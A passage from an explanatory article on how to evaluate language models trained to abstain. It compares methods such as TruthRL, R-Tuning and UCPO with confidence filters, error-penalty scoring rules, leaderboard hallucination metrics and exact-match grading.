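| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 43.4% | 37.7% | 27.9% | +9.8 | +9.1 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 90.1% | 13.5% | 10.8% | +2.6 | +2.8 | −0.1 |
| Average | 55.8% | 31.3% | 26.9% | +4.4 | +5.0 | −0.7 |

TruthRL had lower risk than the filter in eight of the nine cases, and its answering gain was positive in all nine, averaging 5.1 points. (The table shows 5.0 because the filter's answers also changed slightly in one case when the researchers regenerated them.) TruthRL's choices were about as good as the filter's, with an average rejection precision of 84.3% compared with the filter's 84.6%.

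TruthRL's one loss, with Qwen3-8B on PopQA, shows why the two averages are not enough. Its rejection precision was 89.0%, compared with 90.0% for the filter. Because TruthRL answered only a fifth of the questions, that one-point difference raised its risk by about 4 points, more than its better answers lowered it.

The result would have looked very different with a weaker filter. The table below gives averages over the same nine cases.

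| Confidence score used by the filter | Filter's rejection precision | TruthRL's lead | From answers | From choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 59.5% | 27.5 | 5.1 | 22.5 |
| P(True) | 74.8% | 11.3 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% | 4.4 | 5.0 | −0.7 |

Most of TruthRL's lead over the mean log-probability filter in choosing when to abstain reflects how poor the filter was. The published figures imply that the untuned models got about 55% of the questions wrong, so declining at random would have given a rejection precision of about 55%. The filter did only slightly better than that on average, and slightly worse for the two Qwen models on PopQA.

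Little of this would have been visible from total accuracy alone. TruthRL's total accuracy, calculated from its coverage and risk, was higher than the untuned model's in only two of the nine cases, and by less than a point in both. Its net corrections made up for only about half of the right answers it withheld, so its total accuracy fell by about 3 points on average.

### R-Tuning and UCPO

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained the nine combinations with R-Tuning and with UCPO, a newer reinforcement-learning method that replaces TruthRL's fixed reward for abstaining with one that adjusts during training. Each row of the next table gives average risk at the coverage of one abstention-trained system, so risks can be compared only within a row. The last two columns are for models trained only to answer correctly and then filtered.

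| Coverage set by | Abstention-trained model | Untuned, semantic entropy | Untuned, probe | Accuracy-trained, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

UCPO, like R-Tuning, did worse than a filter applied to the model it started from. The semantic-entropy filter had lower risk in eight of the nine cases. UCPO's worst result was for Qwen3-8B on PopQA, where it answered 41% of the questions and got 72% of those wrong. Declining questions at random would have given an error rate of about 78%.

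The researchers published answering gains and rejection precisions only for TruthRL, so it isn't clear whether R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than the filter because of their answers or their choices of which questions to answer. Either way, a developer who had compared them only with the unfiltered model would have seen precision rise and might have kept a system that a filter could outperform.

### Training for accuracy, then filtering

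If TruthRL beats a good filter only because its answers are better, then ordinary training for accuracy should close the gap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this with a control called TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). They used the same starting models, training questions and algorithm as for TruthRL, but gave a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so the model had no reason to abstain. They then filtered the new model's answers to match the coverage of each abstention-trained system.

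Accuracy training raised forced-answer accuracy in all nine cases, by 2.4 to 5.9 points. It also made filtering work better. With the same type of filter at the same coverage, the accuracy-trained model had lower risk than the untuned one in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.6 points on average.

With a probe, the control had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average. With semantic entropy, the average was only 0.2 points lower. The comparisons include three versions of TruthRL trained with different rewards for abstaining. These versions had similar coverage and were compared with the same accuracy-trained models, so the 27 comparisons are much less informative than 27 separate experiments.

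All ten of the probe's losses were on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The next table shows each model's results for the version of TruthRL with a reward of 0 for abstaining, averaged over the three question sets.

| | Untuned, semantic entropy | TruthRL | Accuracy-trained, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9% | 28.6% | 28.1% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.4% | 28.1% | 26.8% | 24.2% |
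| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.6% | 24.1% | 27.3% | 25.6% |

The control and TruthRL perform about the same on Qwen2.5-7B. The control is clearly better on Qwen3-8B, which accounts for all of its average lead. TruthRL is better on Llama, with its largest lead on PopQA, where its risk was 27.9%, compared with 30.8% for the control with a probe.

In the control, accuracy training and a filter together replaced abstention training without raising risk on average, but TruthRL still had an advantage with one of the three models. All three models are small, and the experiment covered only short factual questions without documents. Wei and colleagues saw the clearest accuracy gains when the model had documents to consult, and nobody has yet run this control in that setting.

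### How accuracy training can weaken a filter

The accuracy-trained model had higher risk than the untuned one in nine of the 90 comparisons. All nine used semantic entropy, and seven were on NQ. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-7B at 14.7% coverage, accuracy training raised the filter's risk from 19.8% to 36.9%, even though the model had become more accurate overall.

One likely cause is that training made the model repeat its wrong answers more consistently. More answers would then tie for the highest semantic-entropy score, and lowering coverage would no longer remove many errors. The published risks fit this explanation. As coverage fell from 51% to 15%, the filter's risk on NQ dropped from 46% to 20% for the untuned model, but only from 43% to 37% for the accuracy-trained one.

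Zhang, Wang and colleagues also measured AUROC before and after accuracy training. Most changes were modest for the two Qwen models. For Llama, the three scores that don't use labels (mean log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy) often became much worse at ranking answers, especially on NQ and TriviaQA. Probes worsened less, probably because the researchers fitted a new one to each trained model. The gains in accuracy usually outweighed any loss in ranking, so AURC fell in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence score, including many in which AUROC had also fallen.

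*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a related change in Qwen3-8B after accuracy training on mathematics. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its confidence scores varied less. This makes the model overconfident, including when it is wrong. This overconfidence doesn't necessarily harm a filter with fixed coverage, which depends only on the order of the scores, but a confidence threshold chosen before training would let far more answers through.

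Accuracy training doesn't always weaken semantic entropy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* ran four tests on each of three models trained for accuracy on HotpotQA. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose in six of the twelve cases and fell in the other six. For Llama, it rose from 0.71 to 0.81 on HotpotQA, but fell from 0.74 to 0.70 on NQ-Open and from 0.84 to 0.83 on TriviaQA.

The same paper proposes a reward, CSR, that protects the signal. An ordinary accuracy reward treats all wrong responses alike, so it doesn't discourage a model from repeating the same wrong answer. CSR also rewards correct responses that agree with the others in their group and wrong responses that disagree. On HotpotQA, it raised Llama's AUROC to 0.91, but accuracy was 27.0%, compared with 30.8% for accuracy training alone. On NQ-Open, AUROC was 0.77 and accuracy was within a point of the accuracy-trained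 model's. A developer who plans to use semantic entropy could therefore give up a little accuracy for a better filter, while one who plans to use a probe may not need to.

### TruthRL's own explanation

Wei and colleagues instead credit TruthRL's gains to the model's better recognition of what it doesn't know. Their main evidence comes from difficult CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. The Llama version of TruthRL with retrieval abstained on 84.5% of these questions and answered the other 15.5% incorrectly. It abstained on only 24% of the whole test, so it was not declining at random. Models trained only to answer correctly got nearly all the difficult questions wrong.

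This shows that TruthRL learned to decline questions it would probably get wrong. It doesn't show that the untuned model lacked the information needed to do the same, because Wei and colleagues didn't run a confidence filter on the same questions. Earlier in the paper, they sampled several responses from the untuned model and took the most common one. With more samples, wrong answers became rarer, while correct answers and abstentions became more common. They concluded that the untuned model already had considerable potential to be more truthful, which fits what Zhang, Wang and colleagues found with semantic entropy.

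The two explanations are compatible because their baselines differ. TruthRL is much better at declining than the untuned model alone, but no better than the untuned model with a good filter.

Another result from Wei and colleagues also looks more like better answering. They tested the models on CRAG questions that name the possible answers, such as which of two things is larger, because such questions tend to prompt guesses. The untuned model answered 39.8% of them wrong, and TruthRL 16.5%. Abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, while correct answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%. Even if TruthRL correctly answered every question the untuned model had declined, at least 8.7% of the questions must have changed from wrong to right. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 100 questions, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

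Wei and colleagues also trained a model that could serve as the first half of the accuracy-then-filter control. On CRAG with retrieval, their accuracy-trained Llama model got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, while TruthRL got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong. To match TruthRL, a filter on the accuracy-trained model would have to withhold 20.1 points of wrong answers and only 3.7 points of right ones, a rejection precision of about 84% measured on that model's own answers. At similar coverages, Zhang, Wang and colleagues' semantic-entropy filter reached 84% for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and 77% for Llama on NQ, so a filter might match TruthRL here if it were as precise as the better of these.

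### Where the formula can mislead

The formula is arithmetically exact, but its two parts don't always measure the abilities their names suggest. Answering gain has the same selection effect as the Pretrain-W comparison. Rejection precision is calculated by checking the trained model's abstentions against the untuned model's answers, but a model that abstains well should avoid its own current errors.

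In the earlier example, the two models are equally good at answering and at spotting their own errors. They answer different sets of 700 questions out of the 1,000, and each gets 570 right, yet the formula gives the trained model an answering gain of 7.1 points. It also gives the trained model a rejection precision of 73% and the filter one of 90%, which subtracts the same 7.1 points from the trained model. The total difference is correctly zero, but both parts should be zero too.

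This error makes a trained model's answers look better and its choices look worse, which is the pattern Zhang, Wang and colleagues report for TruthRL. Some of TruthRL's answering gain may therefore come from better choices, but the control makes it unlikely that all of it does. TruthRL's net corrections average about 2.8% of all questions, and accuracy training on the same questions raised forced-answer accuracy by at least 2.4 points in every case, so a real improvement of about the size needed was possible with this training data. The researchers couldn't measure TruthRL's forced-answer accuracy directly because they had no answers from it to the questions it declined.

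The answering gain also includes any effect of the prompt's wording on the answers, because TruthRL's prompt allowed it to abstain and the untuned model's didn't. The formula assumes that the untuned model answers every question. If it declines some, the calculation needs extra terms for those that TruthRL answers correctly or incorrectly.

### Swapping the answers and the choices separately

An evaluator can avoid the selection effect by testing each set of answers with each set of choices. This requires forced answers from the trained model. In the example of the two equally good models, the numbers of right answers would be:

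| | On the 700 questions the filter selects | On the 700 questions the trained model selects |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model's answers | 570 | 520 |
| Trained model's answers | 520 | 570 |

The untuned model with its filter is at the top left, and the trained model is at the bottom right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' formula goes from the first to the second through the top right. It switches first to the trained model's choice of questions, which loses 50 right answers, and then to the trained model's answers, which gains 50. Going through the bottom left instead attributes a loss of 50 to the answers and a gain of 50 to the choices. Averaging the two routes gives zero for both parts, which is correct here. When the two routes give such different results, it is better to publish all four numbers than to rely on one split.

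An evaluator can also swap the method of choosing which answers to keep, instead of the list of questions. The trained model answers every question, and a filter computes new confidence scores for the answers. The evaluator then compares the filter with the model's own abstentions at the same coverage to see which chooses better among identical answers. Applying the same kind of filter to the untuned model's answers shows how much the trained model's new answers contribute.

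That second comparison can't completely separate the answers from their confidence scores. Rabanser and Papernot point out that improving a model's probabilities can also improve a confidence score based on them. Training can also improve the answers but make the scores worse, as it did for Llama.

Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) made this kind of swap in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, testing three methods that train image classifiers to abstain. SelectiveNet adds a separate output that scores whether to make a prediction, while Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training add an extra class for abstaining. Image classifiers are easy to test this way because they still produce a label for every image they decline.

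The researchers trained each method on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and compared its own way of choosing when to abstain with choosing by the probability of the most likely class. The table includes an ordinary classifier not trained to abstain.

| | Accuracy on all images | Error at 80% coverage, method's own choice | Error at 80% coverage, highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
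| Ordinary classifier | 85.7% | – | 5.0% |
| SelectiveNet | 86.2% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Deep Gamblers | 86.5% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 86.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |

All three methods produced classifiers that were 0.5 to 0.8 points more accurate than those from ordinary training. With the same simple filter, the error rate at 80% coverage fell from 5.0% for ordinary training to about 4.5% for these methods. But each method's own selection mechanism was worse than the simple filter, by enough to cancel the gain. Feng and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had credited the selection mechanisms with improvements that came from better classifiers.

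The swap can also show when the answers are at fault. Feng and colleagues trained a separate SelectiveNet model for each target coverage, and the one for 10% coverage got 99% of its predictions wrong. Replacing its method of selecting which images to classify made no difference, so the classifier had failed. They suggest that the training method had let the model ignore most of the training images. On CIFAR-10, error rates were too low for a conclusive comparison between selection methods.

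For language models, researchers have published only parts of this design. Terven and colleagues kept the untuned model's answers fixed and changed the selector, so the improvement they found must come from better choices. Their reinforcement-learning runs changed answers and abstentions together, and they didn't separate the two. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' control instead kept the type of filter fixed and varied the answers, using those of the untuned and accuracy-trained models.

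They also tried adding a probe to TruthRL for Qwen3-8B, fitted only to the questions that TruthRL answered. On NQ and PopQA, this combination matched and sometimes beat the accuracy-trained model with a probe at low coverage, but did worse near TruthRL's original coverage. On TriviaQA, the two were about the same throughout. So TruthRL's answers may be as useful as the accuracy-trained model's when a probe is used to select which answers to keep. But the probe could select only from the questions TruthRL had answered, so this test doesn't show how the two models' answers compare over the full set.

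## Scoring rules that penalize wrong answers

Splitting an accuracy lead into better answers and better choices of which questions to answer shows where the lead came from. A developer may also need to know which of two systems is more useful when they answer different numbers of questions. That depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which an error penalty expresses as a number.

### When an answer is worth the risk

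Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better only when

p > t = L / (1 + L)

| Error penalty (L) | Answer if the chance of being right is above (t) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
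| 9 | 90% |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess is at least as good as an abstention. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives very little.

The same rule can be written on other scales. Kalai and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, because an instruction that abstaining earns 75% credit may be easier for a model to follow. Terven and colleagues use 1 − t, 0 and −t. All three scales rank systems in the same order at any single threshold, but may rank them differently when scores are averaged over several thresholds. For example, a system that scores 0.3 at L = 1 and −0.6 at L = 9 has a lower average than one that scores 0.1 and −0.1, but a higher average on Terven and colleagues' scale, which gives less weight to the score at the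 larger penalty.

The threshold rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* dealt with pattern-recognition machines that can reject an input instead of labelling it. Under Chow's rule, the machine labels an input only if its best guess is likely enough to be right. The threshold depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection.

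Exams with negative marking use the same arithmetic. If each question has five options and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, t is 20%, the chance that a blind guess is right. Blind guessing then gains nothing on average, but a student who can rule out one option should guess.

### How the penalty changes the ranking

In the running example of 1,000 questions, the untuned model scores 500 − 500L, the trained model 420 − 180L, and the filtered model 390 − 210L.

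| | L = 0 | L = 0.25 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model, answers everything | 500 | 375 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Untuned model with filter, answers 600 | 390 | 337.5 | 180 | −240 |
| Abstention-trained model, answers 600 | 420 | 375 | 240 | −120 |
| Declining everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The untuned model scores higher than the trained one when the penalty L is below 0.25, and the trained model scores higher when L is above that. The untuned model answers 400 more questions, giving 80 more right answers and 320 more wrong ones, so right answers make up 20% of the difference, which equals t when L is 0.25. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5-mini scores higher than o4-mini on SimpleQA, without stated scoring, once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.08 points.

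The trained model and the filter answer the same number of questions, so the penalty can't change their order. For a system with coverage c and risk r, the average score per question is

c × (1 − (1 + L)r)

At equal coverage, the system with lower risk scores higher at every penalty L. The trained model scores 30 points higher than the filter with no penalty and 120 points higher at L = 3.

But an operator can adjust the filter to suit the penalty. At L = 0.1, switching the filter off gives 450 points, against 402 for the trained model. At L = 3, all three systems score below zero because none reaches 75% precision, but the operator could raise the filter's threshold to release fewer answers. An abstention-trained model that can't change its coverage may do better in the comparison at 600 questions but be the worse choice for some uses.

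A score that subtracts L points for each wrong answer shows which system is more useful at that penalty, but not why. The trained model could have reached its 420 right and 180 wrong answers in either of two ways, and both give the same score at every L. TruthRL's truthfulness score is this rule with L = 1.

### Telling the model the penalty

Evaluators usually apply a penalty after the model has responded, so the model cannot adapt to it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. In February 2026, they tested this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each model once without mentioning the scoring and then with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, expressed as credit for abstaining.

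They also tested a simple filter to reduce hallucinations. The model answers twice, then judges whether its answers are consistent. If they are, the system outputs the first answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know".

The table shows its effect when the question didn't mention scoring. The shares come from subtracting the published scores at L = 0 and L = 1, so rounding could shift them by about a point.

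| | Correct / wrong | Precision | Correct / wrong, with check | Precision, with check | Check pays when L is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 72% | 61% / 9% | 87% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 53% | 42% / 14% | 75% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 51% | 36% / 15% | 71% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 55% | 34% / 20% | 63% | 0.3 |

Precision rose by 8 to 22 points, although the answers did not improve. Total accuracy fell for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, all four models scored higher with the check than without it.

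Stating the penalty also helped. The next table gives average scores per question at L = 1.

| | Penalty not stated | Not stated, with check | Penalty stated | Stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped Grok 4 as much as the consistency check did. The check helped Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 much more than stating the penalty did. All four models did best with both.

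At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better abstaining every time. Their precision must have been below 75% at a penalty of 3 and below 90% at a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The check raised the scores at these penalties too.

With open rubrics, the check also improved total accuracy by 1 or 2 points when the stated penalty was 0. Abstaining is pointless at that penalty, so the researchers instead had the model pick the better of its two answers. That small gain came from better answers, whereas the gains at higher penalties could come from declining to answer.

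### Several operating points from one model

A model whose responses don't change with the penalty has only one coverage and one risk. If a model instead declines more when the stated penalty is higher, each penalty gives another point on the risk-coverage graph. Kalai and colleagues found that models abstained more as the stated threshold rose in all cases but one.

By changing the stated penalty for wrong answers, an evaluator can test an abstention-trained model at several coverages without retraining it. The evaluator runs the test at penalties of, say, 0, 1, 3 and 9, calculates the coverage and risk of each run, and compares each run with a filter on the untuned model at the same coverage. Running the untuned model with the same stated penalties shows how much of the trained model's ability to adjust existed before training.

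Scoring every run at every penalty shows whether the model adjusts to the stated penalty by the right amount. The run with a stated penalty of 3 should score highest when wrong answers actually lose 3 points. If the run with a stated penalty of 9 scores higher, the model answers too readily when told the penalty is 3.

This method controls coverage less precisely than a filter does. The evaluator chooses the penalty but not the resulting coverage, and the model must retake the whole test for each point. The wording can also change the answers themselves, so the points may differ in more than which questions the model declines. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, which is a reason to test without a stated penalty as well.

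### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

One public leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), already penalizes wrong answers. It tests factual knowledge in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An AI agent writes the questions from reliable sources, and people review them. When the benchmark launched, the company behind it, Artificial Analysis (2025), reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

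The net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so L is 1 and t is 50%. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Most models score lower on this version than on the original because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

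The leaderboard also gives a hallucination rate, with an unusual definition:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

It divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct. The more common definitions divide by all questions or, for risk, by the questions answered. The running example shows how much the results can differ.

| | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of answered questions (risk) | Wrong, share of responses that were not correct |
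|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Untuned model, 400 declined at random | 30% | 50% | 43% |
| Untuned model with filter | 21% | 35% | 34% |
| Abstention-trained model | 18% | 30% | 31% |

Under the last definition, a model that answers every question and gets at least one wrong has a rate of 100%, even if 99% of its answers are right. Withholding right answers lowers the rate. If the trained model declined another 100 questions that it would have got right, its rate would fall from 31% to 26%, although its precision would fall too.

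*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, wrongly describes the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and 43% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. The article's definition can't produce Gemini's 88%, because a model that got 54% of all questions right could have got at most 46% of its answers wrong. With the correct definition, Gemini got about 40% of all questions wrong and Opus about 33%. Leaving aside partly correct answers, both models got about 43% of their answers wrong, so the 30-point difference in hallucination rate came from Gemini declining fewer questions.

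The November leaders differ in reliability. Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% hallucination rate and net score imply that it got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong, and declined or was partly correct on 37%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, which implies 22% wrong and 10% declined or partly correct. Gemini leads at L = 1, but Fable would lead if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point. Fable might also match Gemini's precision if a filter withheld its least certain answers, so the scores don't show which model would be more reliable at equal coverage.

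The overall ranking of models on the company's site combines these measures differently. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of version 5.0 of the index, and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) makes up 5%. No single error penalty matches this combination. If the index adds the weighted percentages, replacing a few of Fable 5.1's abstentions with right answers would add almost nothing to its score, because its wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly, which would raise its hallucination rate.

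### Penalties as training rewards

A developer can also include a penalty for wrong answers in the reward for reinforcement learning. If the trained model followed the threshold rule, changing the reward would change its coverage predictably. In published experiments, coverage often does not change as predicted.

TruthRL gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, so if an abstention earns a reward of a, answering is better when

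p > (1 + a) / 2

A reward of −1 for abstaining puts the threshold at 0%, −0.9 at 5%, −0.5 at 25%, 0 at 50% and +0.5 at 75%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained separate versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with abstention rewards of −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0 on each of their three question sets. At −1, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, although a model following the scoring rule would have declined only questions it had less than a 5% chance of getting right. Raising the reward further changed coverage little and sometimes increased it.

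Their main experiment shows the same problem with a wider range of rewards and three models. The table gives coverage.

| | Reward −0.5 (threshold 25%) | Reward 0 (threshold 50%) | Reward +0.5 (threshold 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQ | 51.7% | 50.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 19.5% | 19.7% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 73.9% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, NQ | 50.1% | 50.5% | 46.4% |
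| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 20.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 79.1% | 78.1% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ | 74.2% | 77.5% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 38.2% | 43.4% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 91.7% | 90.1% | 92.4% |

In four of the nine cases, the models with the highest reward for abstaining answered more questions than those with the lowest. With a reward of +0.5, six of the nine had precision below 75% on the test, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining.

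GRPO's normalization probably accounts for much of the abrupt drop. Suppose that four of the five responses to a question are wrong, scoring −1 each, and the fifth is an abstention. If abstaining also scores −1, all five tie. If it scores −0.9, the abstention is 0.08 above the group's average, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.04 gives it an advantage of 2. If it scores 0, the abstention is 0.8 above average and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the advantage is still 2. On questions that the model keeps getting wrong, scoring abstention a tenth of a point above a wrong answer therefore encourages it as strongly as scoring it a full point above.

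The size of the abstention reward should still matter in groups that include a right answer. In a group with one right answer, one abstention and three wrong answers, the abstention scores below the group average if its reward is −0.9 and above it if its reward is 0. So normalization explains the drop better than it explains why coverage changed so little afterwards.

### How a penalty can train a model into silence

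Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyze a more extreme failure, in which a model learns to decline almost every question, including ones it can answer. They use the +1, 0 and −L rule and write the model's chance of answering a question as σ(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−v)), where v is a number that training adjusts.

Training of this kind usually includes an anchor, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If q is the chance that an answer would be right, β is the strength of the anchor and v₀ is the original value of v, then the push on v is

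σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × [(1 + L)q − L − β(v − v₀)]

The factor in front of the bracket multiplies both the expected score for answering and the pull of the anchor. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and it approaches zero as the model stops answering. So the reward for answering and the anchor, which should pull the model back, weaken together.

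This wouldn't make a model stop answering altogether if it could adjust v separately for every question, because training would push it towards answering questions with a positive expected score. But a language model uses shared parameters for many questions. If answering everything loses points on average, the many questions with negative expected scores can lower the answer rate on the good ones too. The good questions will have almost stopped affecting training by the time the bad ones have.

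In Che and colleagues' analysis, the collapse needs three conditions:

- answering every question loses points on average
- questions share a signal of confidence that can vary only within fixed limits
- abstaining is one of the actions that the model learns to take

The untuned model in the running example gets half its answers right, so it meets the first condition at any penalty above 1. At L = 3, it loses an average of 1 point per question if it answers everything and loses nothing if it never answers. The anchor does little to prevent this shift to never answering. For a model that starts by answering 88% of the time on every question, the anchor subtracts about 2.1β for never answering, which is at most about 0.1 points at the usual settings.

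A developer may not notice the collapse from the training curve. Average reward rises towards zero as the model stops making errors, which looks like steady improvement, so the developer has to track coverage separately.

Group normalization can also replace the intended penalty. Once the model rarely answers, a group of G responses usually contains at most one answer. That answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the value of L. Training therefore favours answering whenever q is above 50%, as if L were 1. With L = 4.5, the intended threshold is 82%, so training encourages the model to answer questions with a 50% to 82% chance of success, even though answering them loses points on average.

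Che and colleagues also tested the prediction on language models. Within ten training steps, the penalty rule suppressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to questions it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model later recovered, which can happen after a long delay according to the theory. The proof doesn't cover ordinary transformers, the networks behind most language models, so the case for a collapse in practice depends mainly on these experiments.

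Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite this analysis to explain why TruthRL's coverage stays within a narrow range, but it does not closely match the drop in their sweep. TruthRL's models kept answering between 19% and 92% of the questions, depending on the model and question set, when they could have abstained on all of them. The first condition also fails at an abstention reward of −0.9. Answering everything then earns more than abstaining if more than 5% of the answers are right, and the untuned Qwen2.5-7B got at least 17% of each test right.

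### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues' solution is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Training rewards correct answers and adds a score for the confidence report,

1 − (y − c)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected score is highest when c equals q, the true chance of being right. The push on c is 2(q − c), so even a model that reports zero confidence gets a push of 2q towards the correct value. Nothing makes that push vanish as confidence falls. The system abstains only in use, by withholding answers with a confidence below t.

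In experiments, this training raised coverage, accuracy and calibration together. The reward has the same two parts as RLCR's. The resulting system is an accuracy-trained model with a filter on its stated confidence, so one training run gives a risk-coverage curve. Stated confidence still needs to be compared with other confidence scores, since it ranked answers much worse than self-consistency did for some of the models trained on HotpotQA.

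### Tracing a curve by retraining

The results above show that retraining a model with different rewards is a poor way to draw a risk-coverage curve for abstention training. Each point requires a full training run, and the points tend to cluster, leaving most of the range empty. For Qwen3-8B on PopQA, three training runs spanned only 1.3 percentage points.

Each point also comes from a different model, so the runs can differ in their answers as well as in which questions they answer. Risk can also vary between runs by chance. On PopQA, TruthRL's risk for Qwen3-8B was 34.8%, 31.5% and 34.3% as the abstention reward rose from −0.5 to +0.5, with almost no change in coverage. A line through those points would show little about how risk depends on coverage.

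It is better to compare each trained model with a filter set to the same coverage. A developer who needs several coverages from one abstention-trained model could also state the penalty during training, though varying the stated threshold brought no consistent benefit in Terven and colleagues' runs.

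## Errors that imitate or hide a gain

In the running example, the abstention-trained model leads the filter by 30 correct answers out of 600. A lead of that size can disappear or reverse if the grader is stricter with one system than the other, or if the evaluator counts malformed responses differently.

### Grading by exact match

Exact matching counts an answer as right only if it is the same as a reference answer, apart from details such as capital letters and punctuation, so it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Terven and colleagues used it for their main results and later audited 150 responses. ChatGPT proposed a label for each, and one person reviewed every label. Of the 62 responses that exact matching had marked wrong, 40 were right, 19 wrong and 3 unclear. All 64 that it had marked right were right.

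The researchers deliberately sampled different kinds of result, so 40 out of 62 does not estimate the proportion for the whole test. Correcting the audited responses lowered the learned selector's lead over the calibrated filter on TriviaQA by only 0.0003. On NQ-Open, it raised the selector's score from −0.0120 to −0.0040, with a 95% interval from −0.0152 to 0.0064, so it is no longer clear that always abstaining would have been better. Exact matching also produced the training rewards and labels, so its mistakes may have affected what the models learned.

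Exact matching misleads most when two systems word their answers differently. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) ran InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, on 301 NQ-Open questions, once with no examples in the prompt and once with 64 sample questions and answers.

| Grader | No examples | 64 examples | Difference |
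|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 12.6% | 33.9% | +21.3 |
| InstructGPT | 77.1% | 67.8% | −9.3 |
| People | 71.4% | 75.8% | +4.4 |

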